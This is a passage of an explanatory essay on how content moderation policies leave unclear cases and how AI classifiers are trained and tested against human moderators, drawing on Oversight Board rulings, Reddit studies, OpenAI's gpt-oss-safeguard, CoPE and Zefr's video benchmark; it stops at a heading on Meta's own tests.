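Suppose a woman writes about her late father, who blew up railway bridges in occupied France. "He never regretted it, and I'm so proud of him." Removing this would be cruel, so the moderation team's policy lets people honour their dead. Friends of a man who died while shooting strangers in a supermarket then post that he was braver than any of them. The team could allow tributes only to soldiers, but the woman's father may never have been one. The real difference is that the team thinks her father was on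 the right side. To write that into the policy, the team would need a view on every war in which a user's relatives fought.

Each exception allows the post that prompted it, so the rule has improved. But "news", "joke", "historical" and "honour" all have unclear cases, and the exceptions can combine. A newspaper that quotes the supermarket gunman's friends is reporting the news.

### What moderators know besides the text

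Moderators fill many of these gaps with training, past decisions and a sense of what the rule is for. On Reddit, according to O'Herlihy and Català, they rely on context, precedent and shared norms as well as the written rules. The researchers looked at 6,760 cases where an AI model and human moderators disagreed. A second AI model judged that the written rules could support the first model's decision in 80.6% of them. In some of these cases, the moderators had enforced an unwritten norm. That percentage is probably too high, because the judgement came from another AI model and because a decision to leave a post up can be defended whenever there is no clear violation.

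Frontline reviewers at a large company have less freedom. *CoPE* notes that specialist teams can consider edge cases but have time for only a tiny fraction of decisions. Their answers can reach everyone else as internal guidance, which the public may never see.

A classifier that gets only the published policy has none of this guidance. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that a language model relies on past language and context, whereas moderators have to judge how people are using words now. It concludes that AI can only look backward. That seems too strong, because a service can put recent posts in the model's instructions. But somebody still has to notice that usage has changed and choose the posts.

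### When the letter and the purpose disagree

In April 2022, Sri Lanka was running out of foreign currency and medicine, and a medical trade union asked on Facebook for donations of drugs. The Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, considered this post in *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023).

Meta's rules forbade asking for prescription drugs, except when discussing their affordability, accessibility or efficacy in a medical context. The Oversight Board found that an appeal for drugs during a shortage broke the rule. The exception could be read to cover a shortage, but Meta's internal guidelines gave examples such as a discount on a prescription.

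The rule's stated purpose was to encourage safety, and removing an appeal for scarce medicine would have done the opposite. Meta therefore made a "spirit of the policy" allowance, which it uses when a strict reading of a rule conflicts with the rule's purpose and the company's values. Only internal teams can grant these allowances, but frontline reviewers then apply them. Meta granted this one for two weeks from April 27, then kept extending it until November 10. A classifier that followed the published text perfectly would have been wrong about such posts for more than six months, until the allowance ended.

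The purpose didn't settle the matter by itself either, because a ban also protects people. The World Health Organization warns that donated drugs may have expired or been stored badly. The Board decided that the shortage mattered more and approved the allowance, but it criticised Meta for keeping such exemptions secret. Meta had made similar allowances in Cuba, Lebanon and Ukraine, and the Board suggested that it consider writing an exception into the policy when it regularly makes allowances for the same purpose.

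Meta has also used the allowance to remove a post. The Oversight Board's *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage* concerns an Instagram video of a beautician preparing a 14-year-old girl for her wedding. The video had about 10.9 million views, and 203 users reported it, but reviewers repeatedly found no violation. Meta's specialists later removed it under the spirit of the policy, because the rule on human exploitation did not specifically prohibit support for child marriage.

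The Oversight Board agreed with the removal but thought the wording already covered the video, since the beautician was "facilitating" a forced marriage. Meta's internal definition of facilitation was narrower and covered coordinating the transport, transfer or harbouring of victims. The specialists and the Board agreed on the result but disagreed about what the rule meant. The Board wants Meta to use the allowance rarely, because people can't follow rules they have no way of knowing.

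### Written principles and past cases

AI developers face the same problem when they write principles for chatbots. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises answers using a list of written principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 of Anthropic's principles and asked five other models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The share was over 85% for a principle that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". One dissenting model is a low bar for disagreement, and it is hard to say whether some answers, such as a recipe for banana bread, comply with that principle.

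The researchers borrowed two remedies from law. First, they gave every model the same method of interpretation, such as sticking closely to the words or reading them in light of their purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, though the effect depended on the principle. Second, they rewrote a principle until different methods of interpretation gave the same answer. For a principle about torture, disagreement, measured by entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

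However, the original rule required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only barred it from promoting or condoning torture. The banana bread recipe clearly passes the new version but arguably fails the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the rewrite seems to have produced agreement partly by making the rule easier to judge. He and his colleagues accept that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended.

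Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise, since it may show that a principle has several reasonable readings. They argue that agreement among all the models could be worse, because it would hide the fact that anyone had made a choice. They also accept that a model often has to pick one reading, as a moderation service does. Their objection matters more to the question of who chooses the reading. A policy team that rewrites a rule can explain its choice and change it later, but when a model settles on one meaning of "harmful", users may not know there was a choice to challenge.

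Some researchers would add past decisions to the written principles. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed building a collection of cases with help from experts, the public and language models. The main argument for this approach, set out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that people can often agree on a case when they can't agree on a principle. For example, the policy team could decide to keep the tribute to the French saboteur without agreeing on which wars are just.

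Hart thought examples could be unclear too. In his example, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is how to behave, but the boy still has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses. Similarly, the French case won't settle how to judge a tribute to a grandfather who bombed a café during a colonial war. Both men fought an occupying power, but only one attacked a café. As the team decides more cases, it will become clearer which differences matter, and the service can supply those cases to a classifier.

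### Would a longer policy solve it?

O'Herlihy and Català tested this on r/AskReddit, a large forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. An AI model checked the same 37,286 decisions against three versions of the rules. It marked a decision as ambiguous if the rules could also have supported the opposite one.

| Version of the rules | Ambiguous decisions | Ambiguous removals |
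|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| Headings with short descriptions | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full text with exceptions and examples | 7.4% | 10.2% |

A longer policy helps, but most of the gain came from the short descriptions. The full text, with its exceptions and worked examples, made no difference to removals, and about 2,760 decisions were still ambiguous. These figures depend on how the AI model assessed ambiguity. The researchers compared its assessments with people's on only 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66.

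Extra rules also create more chances for conflict. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and forty make 780. Most pairs will never apply to the same post, but the team can't know in advance which ones will. Moderators have to know the rules, too. Facebook once lost track of its guidance on an exception to its policy on dangerous organisations for three years, and the loss was discovered only because the Oversight Board took up a case about the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan.

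Platforms also keep revising their policies. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board by the end of 2025, although not all of them concerned the wording of rules.

### Does it matter, if most cases are easy?

Hart thought that general terms would be useless without plenty of clear cases. On r/AskReddit, the full rules settled 92.6% of decisions, by the AI model's count. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using language models to handle the easy cases and help human experts with the hard ones.

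A policy can settle nearly every post, because most are clearly harmless, and still leave unclear cases as a large share of removals. Imagine 100,000 posts, of which 98,500 are clearly fine, 1,000 clearly break the rules and 500 are unclear. The policy settles 99.5% of them. If moderators remove all the clear violations and half of the unclear posts, they take down 1,250 posts. The policy didn't settle 250 of those removals, or one in five.

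Ambiguous cases aren't spread evenly across communities. O'Herlihy and Català sorted 270 Reddit communities into three groups. In the largest group, with 165 communities, an average of 7% of decisions were ambiguous. The average was 23% in the group of 65 communities and 36% in the group of 40. A service that looked only at its overall average could badly misjudge how well its rules work in a particular forum.

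Tests can make the problem look smaller than it is. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate images with text, leaves out cases that depend on unknown intent, audience or identity, or on a policy with several incompatible readings. This is sensible because nobody could give those cases a reliable reference label, but a text-only version of the benchmark would therefore exclude "Hope you've got good locks".

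## How is a classifier taught to judge as people do?

A classifier has only what its developers supply, while a moderator with an unclear case can reread the rule, look up what the team did last time or ask a colleague. Developers can train the classifier on thousands of labelled posts, give it the written policy, show it a few similar past cases, or have it predict how particular people would judge a post.

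### Training on labelled examples

A training program runs each labelled post through the model, compares the model's score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring that score closer to the label. After many passes, the model gives high scores to posts that resemble the ones people marked as violating.

The labels used to train a classifier don't include people's reasons for choosing them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If nearly all the threats in the collection contain a word like "kill" or "hurt", the classifier can identify most of them by relying on those words, and it will then give a low score to a threat without them, such as "Hope you've got good locks".

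Violating posts are also hard to collect. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a team that labels 10,000 random posts will find about ten violations. Some kinds are rarer still. Kumar, Xi and colleagues at Google (2026) study ads that become offensive only when they appear next to a particular search. An ad for weight-loss pills might be fine on most searches but not on one about anorexia.

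Active learning gets more out of each label by using the current model to choose which posts people label next. The team labels a small batch, trains a first model and runs it over a large unlabelled pool. Annotators then label the posts with scores near the middle, where the model is least certain, or posts that look like a rare violation. The team adds the new labels, trains again and repeats. If one post in a thousand violates the policy, about 8% of the posts flagged by the earlier example classifier are real violations. Labelling 10,000 flagged posts would therefore turn up about 800 violations, compared with about ten in 10,000 posts chosen at random.

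*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team had to define the categories, write labelling instructions and check the quality of the labels. They used active learning to capture rare events.

In theory, choosing which posts to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose posts could be placed on a scale from 0 to 1, from the mildest to the most threatening, with a single cut-off between harmless and violating. Labelling the post in the middle of the range still in doubt halves that range, so after ten labels only 1/1,024 of the scale is still in doubt. With randomly chosen posts, the part in doubt shrinks roughly as 1/*n* for *n* labels, so the same precision takes about a thousand labels.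 MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* gives these rates as 2^(−*n*) and *n*^(−1), and adds that large models are too expensive to retrain after every label, so teams choose posts in batches.

Real posts don't line up like this, and people don't answer consistently. People find the posts nearest the cut-off hardest to judge, and annotators of the Jigsaw comments often contradicted themselves when the vote was close. One wrong answer early in the halving puts all the later questions in the wrong part of the line.

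Active learning needs fewer labels but better ones. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google procedure built on this idea. A language model labels a large pool of posts, and software groups similar posts to find where violating and harmless ones overlap. Experts then label only the posts in those overlaps. After each round of training, the team uses kappa to measure agreement between the model and the experts. According to the summary, the procedure can at best cut the training data by a factor of 10,000 with no loss of performance.

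Active learning can also miss harmful posts that the model confidently scores as harmless. If the model gives a coded threat a score of 0.02, the threat will never be among the uncertain posts that go to annotators.

### Copying moderators, mistakes included

A large platform already has millions of labels from its moderators' past decisions. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times, Meta trains its moderation models on decisions by human reviewers. Meta also says that its newer models make fewer mistakes than people do. Whether a model can make fewer mistakes than the people it learned from depends on the kind of mistake.

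Suppose a model can't distinguish between 1,000 harmless comments, and moderators wrongly removed 150 of them because they were tired or clicked the wrong button. The model learns to give all such comments a score of about 0.15. With a removal threshold of 0.5, it leaves them all up, so it makes no mistakes on comments that the moderators got wrong 15% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 harmless comments contain a dialect word that most moderators take for an insult, and the moderators wrongly removed 700 of them. The model learns to score such comments at about 0.7 and removes them all, so training raises the error rate from 70% to 100%. Testing the model against more decisions by the same moderators wouldn't expose the problem, because most of those decisions would contain the same mistake.

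Moderation records also leave out reasons. The moderator removed the comment about locks partly because of the stranger's eleven other comments. If the training data contains only the sentence and the word "removed", the model learns that the sentence is a threat by itself, and it will flag the same sentence when the councillor's brother posts it as a joke.

Public datasets have similar problems. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, merged ten human-labelled collections and converted their categories to "safe" or "unsafe". In one collection, tweets about protests were sorted by whether they described peace or force, and the researchers counted force as unsafe, so a tweet reporting that tear gas had been fired at a crowd calling for "peace and harmony" is labelled "unsafe".

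SafePhi, the model they trained on the merged collection, also classifies this tweet as unsafe. Two other moderation models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, classify it as safe, so the test counts them as wrong. Another tweet, "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child," is labelled unsafe, but SafePhi classifies it as safe. Two tweets are very little evidence, but they fit the pattern above, since the first labelling error came from a rule applied to a whole category and the second looks like a one-off mistake.

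SafePhi scored an F1 of 0.89 on this data, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Some of that lead probably comes from learning the labelling patterns in the collection.

### Letting the model read the policy

An expert can give a language model a written rule to apply each time it makes a decision. She then needs far fewer labels, because she uses them only to check the model's work. The model follows her rule, and where the wording is unclear, it relies on what it learned about threats and insults in its general training.

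OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to improve a policy's wording. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. However, The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* noted that well-trained moderators still did better than GPT-4.

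In one round on ten invented comments, the policy expert starts with this rule: "Remove comments that threaten a person with violence. Keep figures of speech about winning and losing. Keep comments that report somebody else's threat."

| | Comment to or about the councillor | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll be outside your office at six with a bat." | Remove | Remove |
| 2 | "Enjoy your last term, we're voting you out." | Keep | Keep |
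| 3 | "Hope you've got good locks." | Remove | Keep |
| 4 | "She'll get murdered in tonight's debate." | Keep | Remove |
| 5 | "My neighbour said he'd break her legs. I've told the police." | Remove | Keep |
| 6 | "Break her fingers and she'll stop signing things." | Remove | Remove |
| 7 | "This budget is criminal." | Keep | Keep |
| 8 | "Walked past your house today. The new door looks lovely." | Keep | Keep |
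| 9 | "Say that to my face and you'll lose your teeth." | Remove | Remove |
| 10 | "Can somebody fix the streetlights on Mill Road?" | Keep | Keep |

The expert and the model agree on seven comments, for a kappa of 0.40.

They disagree about comment 3 because the rule doesn't mention hints. Both answers are reasonable readings of it. The expert adds a sentence: "Remove hints of violence that refer to the person's home, family or movements."

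The expert mislabelled comment 5. It reports a neighbour's threat, and the rule explicitly protects such reports, but she stopped reading at "break her legs". She changes her label to "keep" and leaves the rule unchanged.

Comment 4 is a model error, because the rule protects figures of speech about winning and losing, and people win and lose debates. Rewording a clear rule might cause errors on other comments, so the expert adds a labelled example to the policy: "They'll get slaughtered at the polls. Keep." She doesn't use comment 4 itself, because the model could then copy the answer. If the model still gets such comments wrong, she can ask engineers to train it further, or she can send these comments to a moderator.

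On the second run, the model removes comment 3 and keeps comment 4, but it now also removes comment 8 because the new sentence mentions the person's home. Agreement is nine out of ten and kappa is 0.80. The expert could narrow the new sentence, or she could reread comment 8 and decide that it is menacing after all. In the second case, agreement would rise because she had changed her label to match the model's. If she keeps a record of her original labels, she can check later how often this happened.

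Ten comments are too few to test the rule. Even if they were a random sample, nine agreements out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 56% to over 99%. The expert also revised the rule while looking at these comments, so she needs new ones to test it. And she never reviewed the seven comments on which she and the model agreed the first time. If they had both misread one of those, she wouldn't have noticed.

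Wang and colleagues built a tool that runs a similar cycle for YouTube creators, who have no policy team. The creator labels comments on which the language model gives inconsistent answers, which is active learning again. Later the tool groups the model's mistakes into common patterns, and the creator can choose which to fix first, approve a change to the written rule, or revise an earlier label. Wang and colleagues wanted people to approve the changes partly because fully automatic methods can paste individual mistakes into the instructions as examples without fixing the cause.

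### Models trained to follow any policy

A general-purpose language model may already lean strongly towards certain judgements of what counts as harmful, so some developers train models specifically to follow whatever policy they are given.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that each read a policy and a piece of content, then write out their reasoning and a conclusion. OpenAI based them on an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding labels that matched the correct judgements of human experts. This training still needs human labels, but it uses them to teach the model how experts get from a rule to a decision.

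OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. These figures look low because the test is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would be right on all five only 47% of the time. On a moderation dataset from 2022, the same training raised F1 by much less, from 80.4% to 82.9%.

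The models work best with short policies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the ideal length at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. Pinterest's instructions are several times the ideal length, at about 3,000 tokens. The guide recommends including definitions, criteria, four to six borderline examples and an order of priority for conflicting rules. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and warns that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy. A policy team may therefore have to leave out exceptions that its human moderators find useful.

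Developers who don't want to write a policy can use one of the ready-made policies introduced in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. A service that adopts them unchanged copies OpenAI's judgement of what is dangerous for teenagers, which may differ from its own moderators' judgement.

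The model's written reasoning can help explain why it disagreed with an expert, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can be made up and can include language that doesn't reflect the policy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. They are also faster and cheaper, so for some subjects OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and passes only that to the reasoning model.

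*CoPE*, from December 2025, describes a smaller model that outputs only a 0 or a 1, with no explanation. Its developers tried to stop it from relying on a general sense of what looks harmful by training it on policies that contradict each other. For example, one hate speech policy bans even minor slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The same comment can violate the first policy and be acceptable under the second, so the model has to use the text of the policy to get both right.

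For each of seven subjects, the developers wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they then made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject, each with its own labels for the same posts. They kept some policies and posts out of training to use for testing.

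F1 scores for CoPE and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already a year and a half old, were as follows.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, developers' own test | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE did at least as well as a far larger model on all six tests, which is good evidence that the training method works. GPT-4o scored very low on harassment because it missed 83% of violations, although everything it flagged was correct. Harassment was also CoPE's worst subject, and the developers don't know whether the data or the subject itself is the cause.

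The method needs policies clear enough that independent readers would give nearly the same labels, so the developers left out any criterion that requires judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Judging the comment about locks depends almost entirely on intent, so it is outside what they set out to teach. They also used only English text.

### When another AI model writes the labels

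People wrote relatively few of CoPE's training labels. The developers drafted a policy and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it without changing its meaning. They then used SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, to label posts under each version. They set aside the posts that got the same label under both, read only the mismatches, corrected those labels and revised the policy. They repeated this process until the two sets of labels had an F1 above 0.9.

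This is a clever way to find unclear wording. But it tests whether one AI system responds consistently to two versions of a text, and a system can be consistently wrong. The paper's standard for a clear policy is agreement among people, which the process doesn't measure directly.

Suppose SafetyKit labels 10,000 posts under both wordings, and people check the 600 on which the labels differ. If SafetyKit misapplies the policy in the same way under both wordings on another 300 posts, those wrong labels enter the training data unchecked. If the test labels come from the same process, they contain the same kind of mistake, so a model that has learned it will be marked correct.

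A model can look closer to human judgement than it is when it is tested against an AI labeller's answers. Suppose the labeller agrees with the policy expert on 90% of posts, and a new model agrees with the labeller on 97%. The new model scores 97% on the test, but its agreement with the expert could be anywhere from 87% to 93%, depending on whether its disagreements with the labeller add new mistakes or correct the labeller's. A model that matched the expert on every post would score 90% on the same test and appear worse.

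CoPE scored four points higher than GPT-4o on the developers' own hate speech test, but no higher on Ethos, which was labelled elsewhere. Shared labelling errors could explain some of that difference, and Ethos's definition of hate speech, which differs from that in the training policies, may also contribute. Shared errors are also a risk in the optional last step of OpenAI's 2023 process, which uses GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

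Test posts written by an AI can be misleading too. Machlovi and colleagues found that existing moderation models averaged an F1 of 0.92 on GPT-written examples of hate speech, while two of those models scored 0.77 and 0.74 on human-labelled data. After training on a tenth of the GPT-written examples, SafePhi did about as well as the established models on the rest, so the examples probably follow patterns that are easy to learn. Some of the human labels are dubious, as the tear gas tweet shows, so the true gap may be smaller.

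A safeguard that takes little work is to have people label a random sample of the posts on which the AI labels agreed. In the example with 10,000 posts, checking 500 of the 9,400 posts with matching labels should find about 16 errors. That would be enough to show there was a problem, and reading those 16 posts might reveal its cause.

### Adding similar past decisions

Moderators often settle an unclear case by recalling a similar one, and software can imitate this. The service needs a searchable collection of past posts with their decisions. A program converts each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new post arrives, the program finds the closest matches and gives them to the model along with their labels. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

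(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

It equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this on two models, Jev and Laya, which take text and return a choice or a probability without explaining it. The paper compared each model's performance with and without the five closest precedents. The table gives ROC AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5.

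| Dataset | Jev alone | Jev with precedents | Laya alone | Laya with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.515 |
| ModerationBench (unsafe Bluesky posts) | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.658 | 0.723 |

Precedents helped Jev on all three datasets but made Laya worse on two, and on HateXplain Laya was barely better than guessing. With precedents, Laya called many more posts offensive, whether or not they were, and its accuracy on OLID fell from 74.5% to 52.9%. Even on ModerationBench, where it became better at ranking posts, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. A service that adds precedents therefore has to test them with its own model and probably reset the threshold.

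The gains were larger when the task was to name the exact rule a post had broken. On a dataset based on 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies, Jev chose the right answer 29.4% of the time with the written policies alone and 51.6% with precedents added. On Reddit comments from a wide range of communities, its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.6%. That is a modest result, because half the comments broke no rule and a program that labelled every comment "no rule broken" would have scored 50%.

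In another version of the Facebook test, Jev got precedents but no written policies, and the researchers replaced the policies' names with meaningless codes. Jev did slightly better with the codes (52.5%) than with the real names (50.9%). The past decisions evidently carried a lot of information by themselves, although Jev could have gained some of the benefit by copying the labels of the nearest posts.

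Because the method copies precedents, it can fail when one of them is wrong. A single wrong decision is a fifth of the evidence when there are only five precedents, though it would hardly matter among thousands of training examples. But the error is also much easier to fix, since staff can correct or delete the precedent without retraining anything.

Similarity in meaning may also be a poor guide to which past decisions are relevant. The nearest match for "Hope you've got good locks" might be "Hope you've got good boots, the path is muddy", which a moderator rightly left up. An embedding of the text can't reflect that the second message came from a friend on a walk, while the first came from someone who had already written to the councillor eleven times that week. Hart's boy in church had the same trouble working out which parts of his father's example mattered.

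### Choosing whose votes to predict

These methods usually produce one answer per post, whereas jury learning keeps the individual votes. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new post. The person running the system then chooses an imaginary jury by allocating seats to annotators with particular characteristics.

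The software draws jurors at random to fill those seats, predicts each juror's answer and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times with different jurors and takes the median of the averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect on the result.

The choice of jury can reverse a decision. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of annotators who have been stalked would call the comment about locks a threat, and 30% of the others would. On a jury of 12 with two seats for people who have been stalked, the expected share of votes for removal is (2 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3) ÷ 12, or about 37%. With eight such seats, it is about 57%. If removal requires a majority, the first jury would usually leave the comment up and the second would usually take it down, even though the model's predictions for each group are the same.

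This makes explicit whose judgement counts, and a service could publish its seat allocation and defend it. But the service could also choose an allocation that produces the decisions it already wanted. No formula can determine how many seats people who have been stalked should get.

This data is harder to obtain than ordinary training data. Developers need to know who gave each label, something about that person, and how they labelled many other items. With only a few labels from someone, the model has to guess their vote from those of similar people, so their seat represents a group average. The developers may also have recorded the wrong characteristics, for example race but not the beliefs that mattered more in the work of Sap and colleagues.

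On a fixed budget, collecting more votes per comment means labelling fewer comments. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) studies this trade-off for test data, and developers of a jury model face it too. A budget of 30,000 labels could cover three votes on each of 10,000 comments or thirty votes on each of 1,000. Thirty votes would show much more clearly who disagrees with whom, but a set of 1,000 comments is less likely to include anything like the comment about locks. Without similar examples, the votes the model predicts for that comment would be little more than guesses.

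## How close do classifiers come to human moderators, in tests and on platforms?

The most direct way to compare a classifier with human moderators is to give both the same posts and have someone else judge which decisions were right. Most tests leave out the moderators and compare the classifier only with reference labels.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* reports results for human moderators and AI models in the same table. It comes from Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from videos they consider unsuitable.

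### Sorting videos for advertisers

Zefr's researchers took 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and content for children, which isn't harmful but which a whisky company, for example, has to avoid. About a third of the videos were in English, and most of the rest were in Arabic, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese or German. Professional reviewers watched up to a minute of each video and marked 823 as risky, meaning they belonged to the category.

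Six AI models received each video's title, thumbnail and transcript, plus either the video or still frames from it. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" meant the video was labelled risky. None of them had been trained on Zefr's labels. The table leaves out an older Gemini model that scored about the same as its successors.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
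|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

The best models missed few risky videos. Judging by its scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 19 of the 823, slightly fewer than the human reviewers, who missed about 25. But it also flagged about 154 of the 677 safe videos, compared with about 13 for the reviewers. A cautious advertiser might accept that, but the people who made the wrongly flagged videos would lose advertising income.

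GPT-4o had the opposite problem, in that it rarely flagged a safe video but missed about 99 of the 276 videos showing death, injury or military conflict. Adding still frames didn't help, as its F1 score in this category was 0.77 with text alone and 0.76 with the frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could process the video directly, rose from 0.79 with text alone to 0.91 with the video.

The models made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and two of them did the same with a lawn care company's video titled "grass dealer". The Gemini models classified adult content about sex toys as content for children, probably because of the word "toys". People made mistakes too. A reviewer marked a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as safe, but all six models marked it as risky, and a senior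 colleague agreed with the models.

The human score of 0.98 is based on corrections like this one. The reviewers' own decisions became the reference labels, and a senior team member checked a sample of them, so the score measures how rarely a senior colleague overruled a reviewer. If a model disagreed with a reviewer about a video that nobody checked, the model's answer was counted as an error.

This could make people look much better than they are. Suppose the reviewers got 150 of the 1,500 videos wrong, and the senior colleague, who checked every video but saw the reviewer's answer first, corrected only 30. The other 120 wrong labels would count as correct, so the reviewers would score 98%. A model that judged every video correctly would score only 92% and appear worse than the reviewers.

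The real reviewers probably did much better than that, because it is usually obvious whether a video features alcohol. Label errors also can't explain the grass dealer. So the human reviewers were probably more accurate than these models, but the study can't show by how much. A second group of reviewers who labelled the same videos without seeing the first group's answers would have given a fairer measure of human accuracy.

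More than half the videos in the test were risky, a far higher share than in a normal feed. If only one video in a hundred were risky and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's flags would be correct, compared with about a third of the human reviewers' flags. Both figures are probably too low, because Zefr drew the safe videos from the same categories as the risky ones, and a holiday video, for example, would be easier to judge. Even so, a much larger share of the human reviewers' flags would be correct.

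The human moderators' disadvantage is cost, at about 65 cents per video compared with about 2 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

### Enforcing Reddit's rules

Applying a forum's rules is much harder than deciding whether a video features alcohol. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on this task. They gave it the descriptions and written rules of 95 subreddits. For each subreddit, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017, and 500 that moderators had left up.

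In the median subreddit, GPT-3.5 agreed with the moderators on 63.7% of comments, while approving every comment would have scored 50%. Its median precision was 83%, but its median recall was only 39.8%. Across all the subreddits, 86.9% of its errors were comments that moderators had removed but it would have left up. It did better on r/movies, with 81.5% accuracy and 95% precision.

It did worst on r/askscience, where its accuracy was 38.5%. This figure is strange because the 87% precision and 11% recall that Kumar and colleagues also give for that forum would produce an accuracy of about 55% if moderators had removed half the comments in the test. The r/askscience sample may have contained more removed comments than the others did. Either way, the model missed nearly nine out of ten removals in a forum where moderators often need outside knowledge to judge a comment.

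The test was a bit unfair to the model, which saw each comment without the surrounding thread. The researchers also downloaded Reddit's rules years after the moderators had made their decisions, so some of those rules may not have existed at the time. Human moderators don't always match the decisions on record either. In two studies by Koshy and colleagues, Reddit moderators differed from them just over a quarter of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-3.5 in this test. The forums and samples were different, but this rough comparison suggests that the gap between the model and a moderator is around ten percentage points rather than 36.

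An update can change such a model's results considerably, which is a bigger worry for anyone using it. Kumar and colleagues ran the same comments and instructions through two versions of GPT-3.5, released in March and June 2023. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%. A forum that switched to the new version without testing it would have gone from missing 37% of removable comments to missing 60%. By comparison, adding Reddit's general etiquette to the instructions, or telling the model to think step by step, barely changed the results on r/movies and r/IAmA.

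Kumar and colleagues also tested several models on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. GPT-3.5 had the most balanced results, with 73% accuracy, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro differed only marginally. The researchers suggest that performance may have reached a plateau. Alternatively, people may disagree about toxicity so often that no model could get much closer to a single set of labels.

Tests on newer models have had mixed results. Haiku agreed only weakly with the reference labels on news comments. Jev got just over half of the Reddit comments right, though it had to name the exact rule, which is harder than GPT-3.5's task. CoPE did far better, but it was tested on unusually clear policies that didn't depend on an author's intent.

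### What Meta says about its own tests

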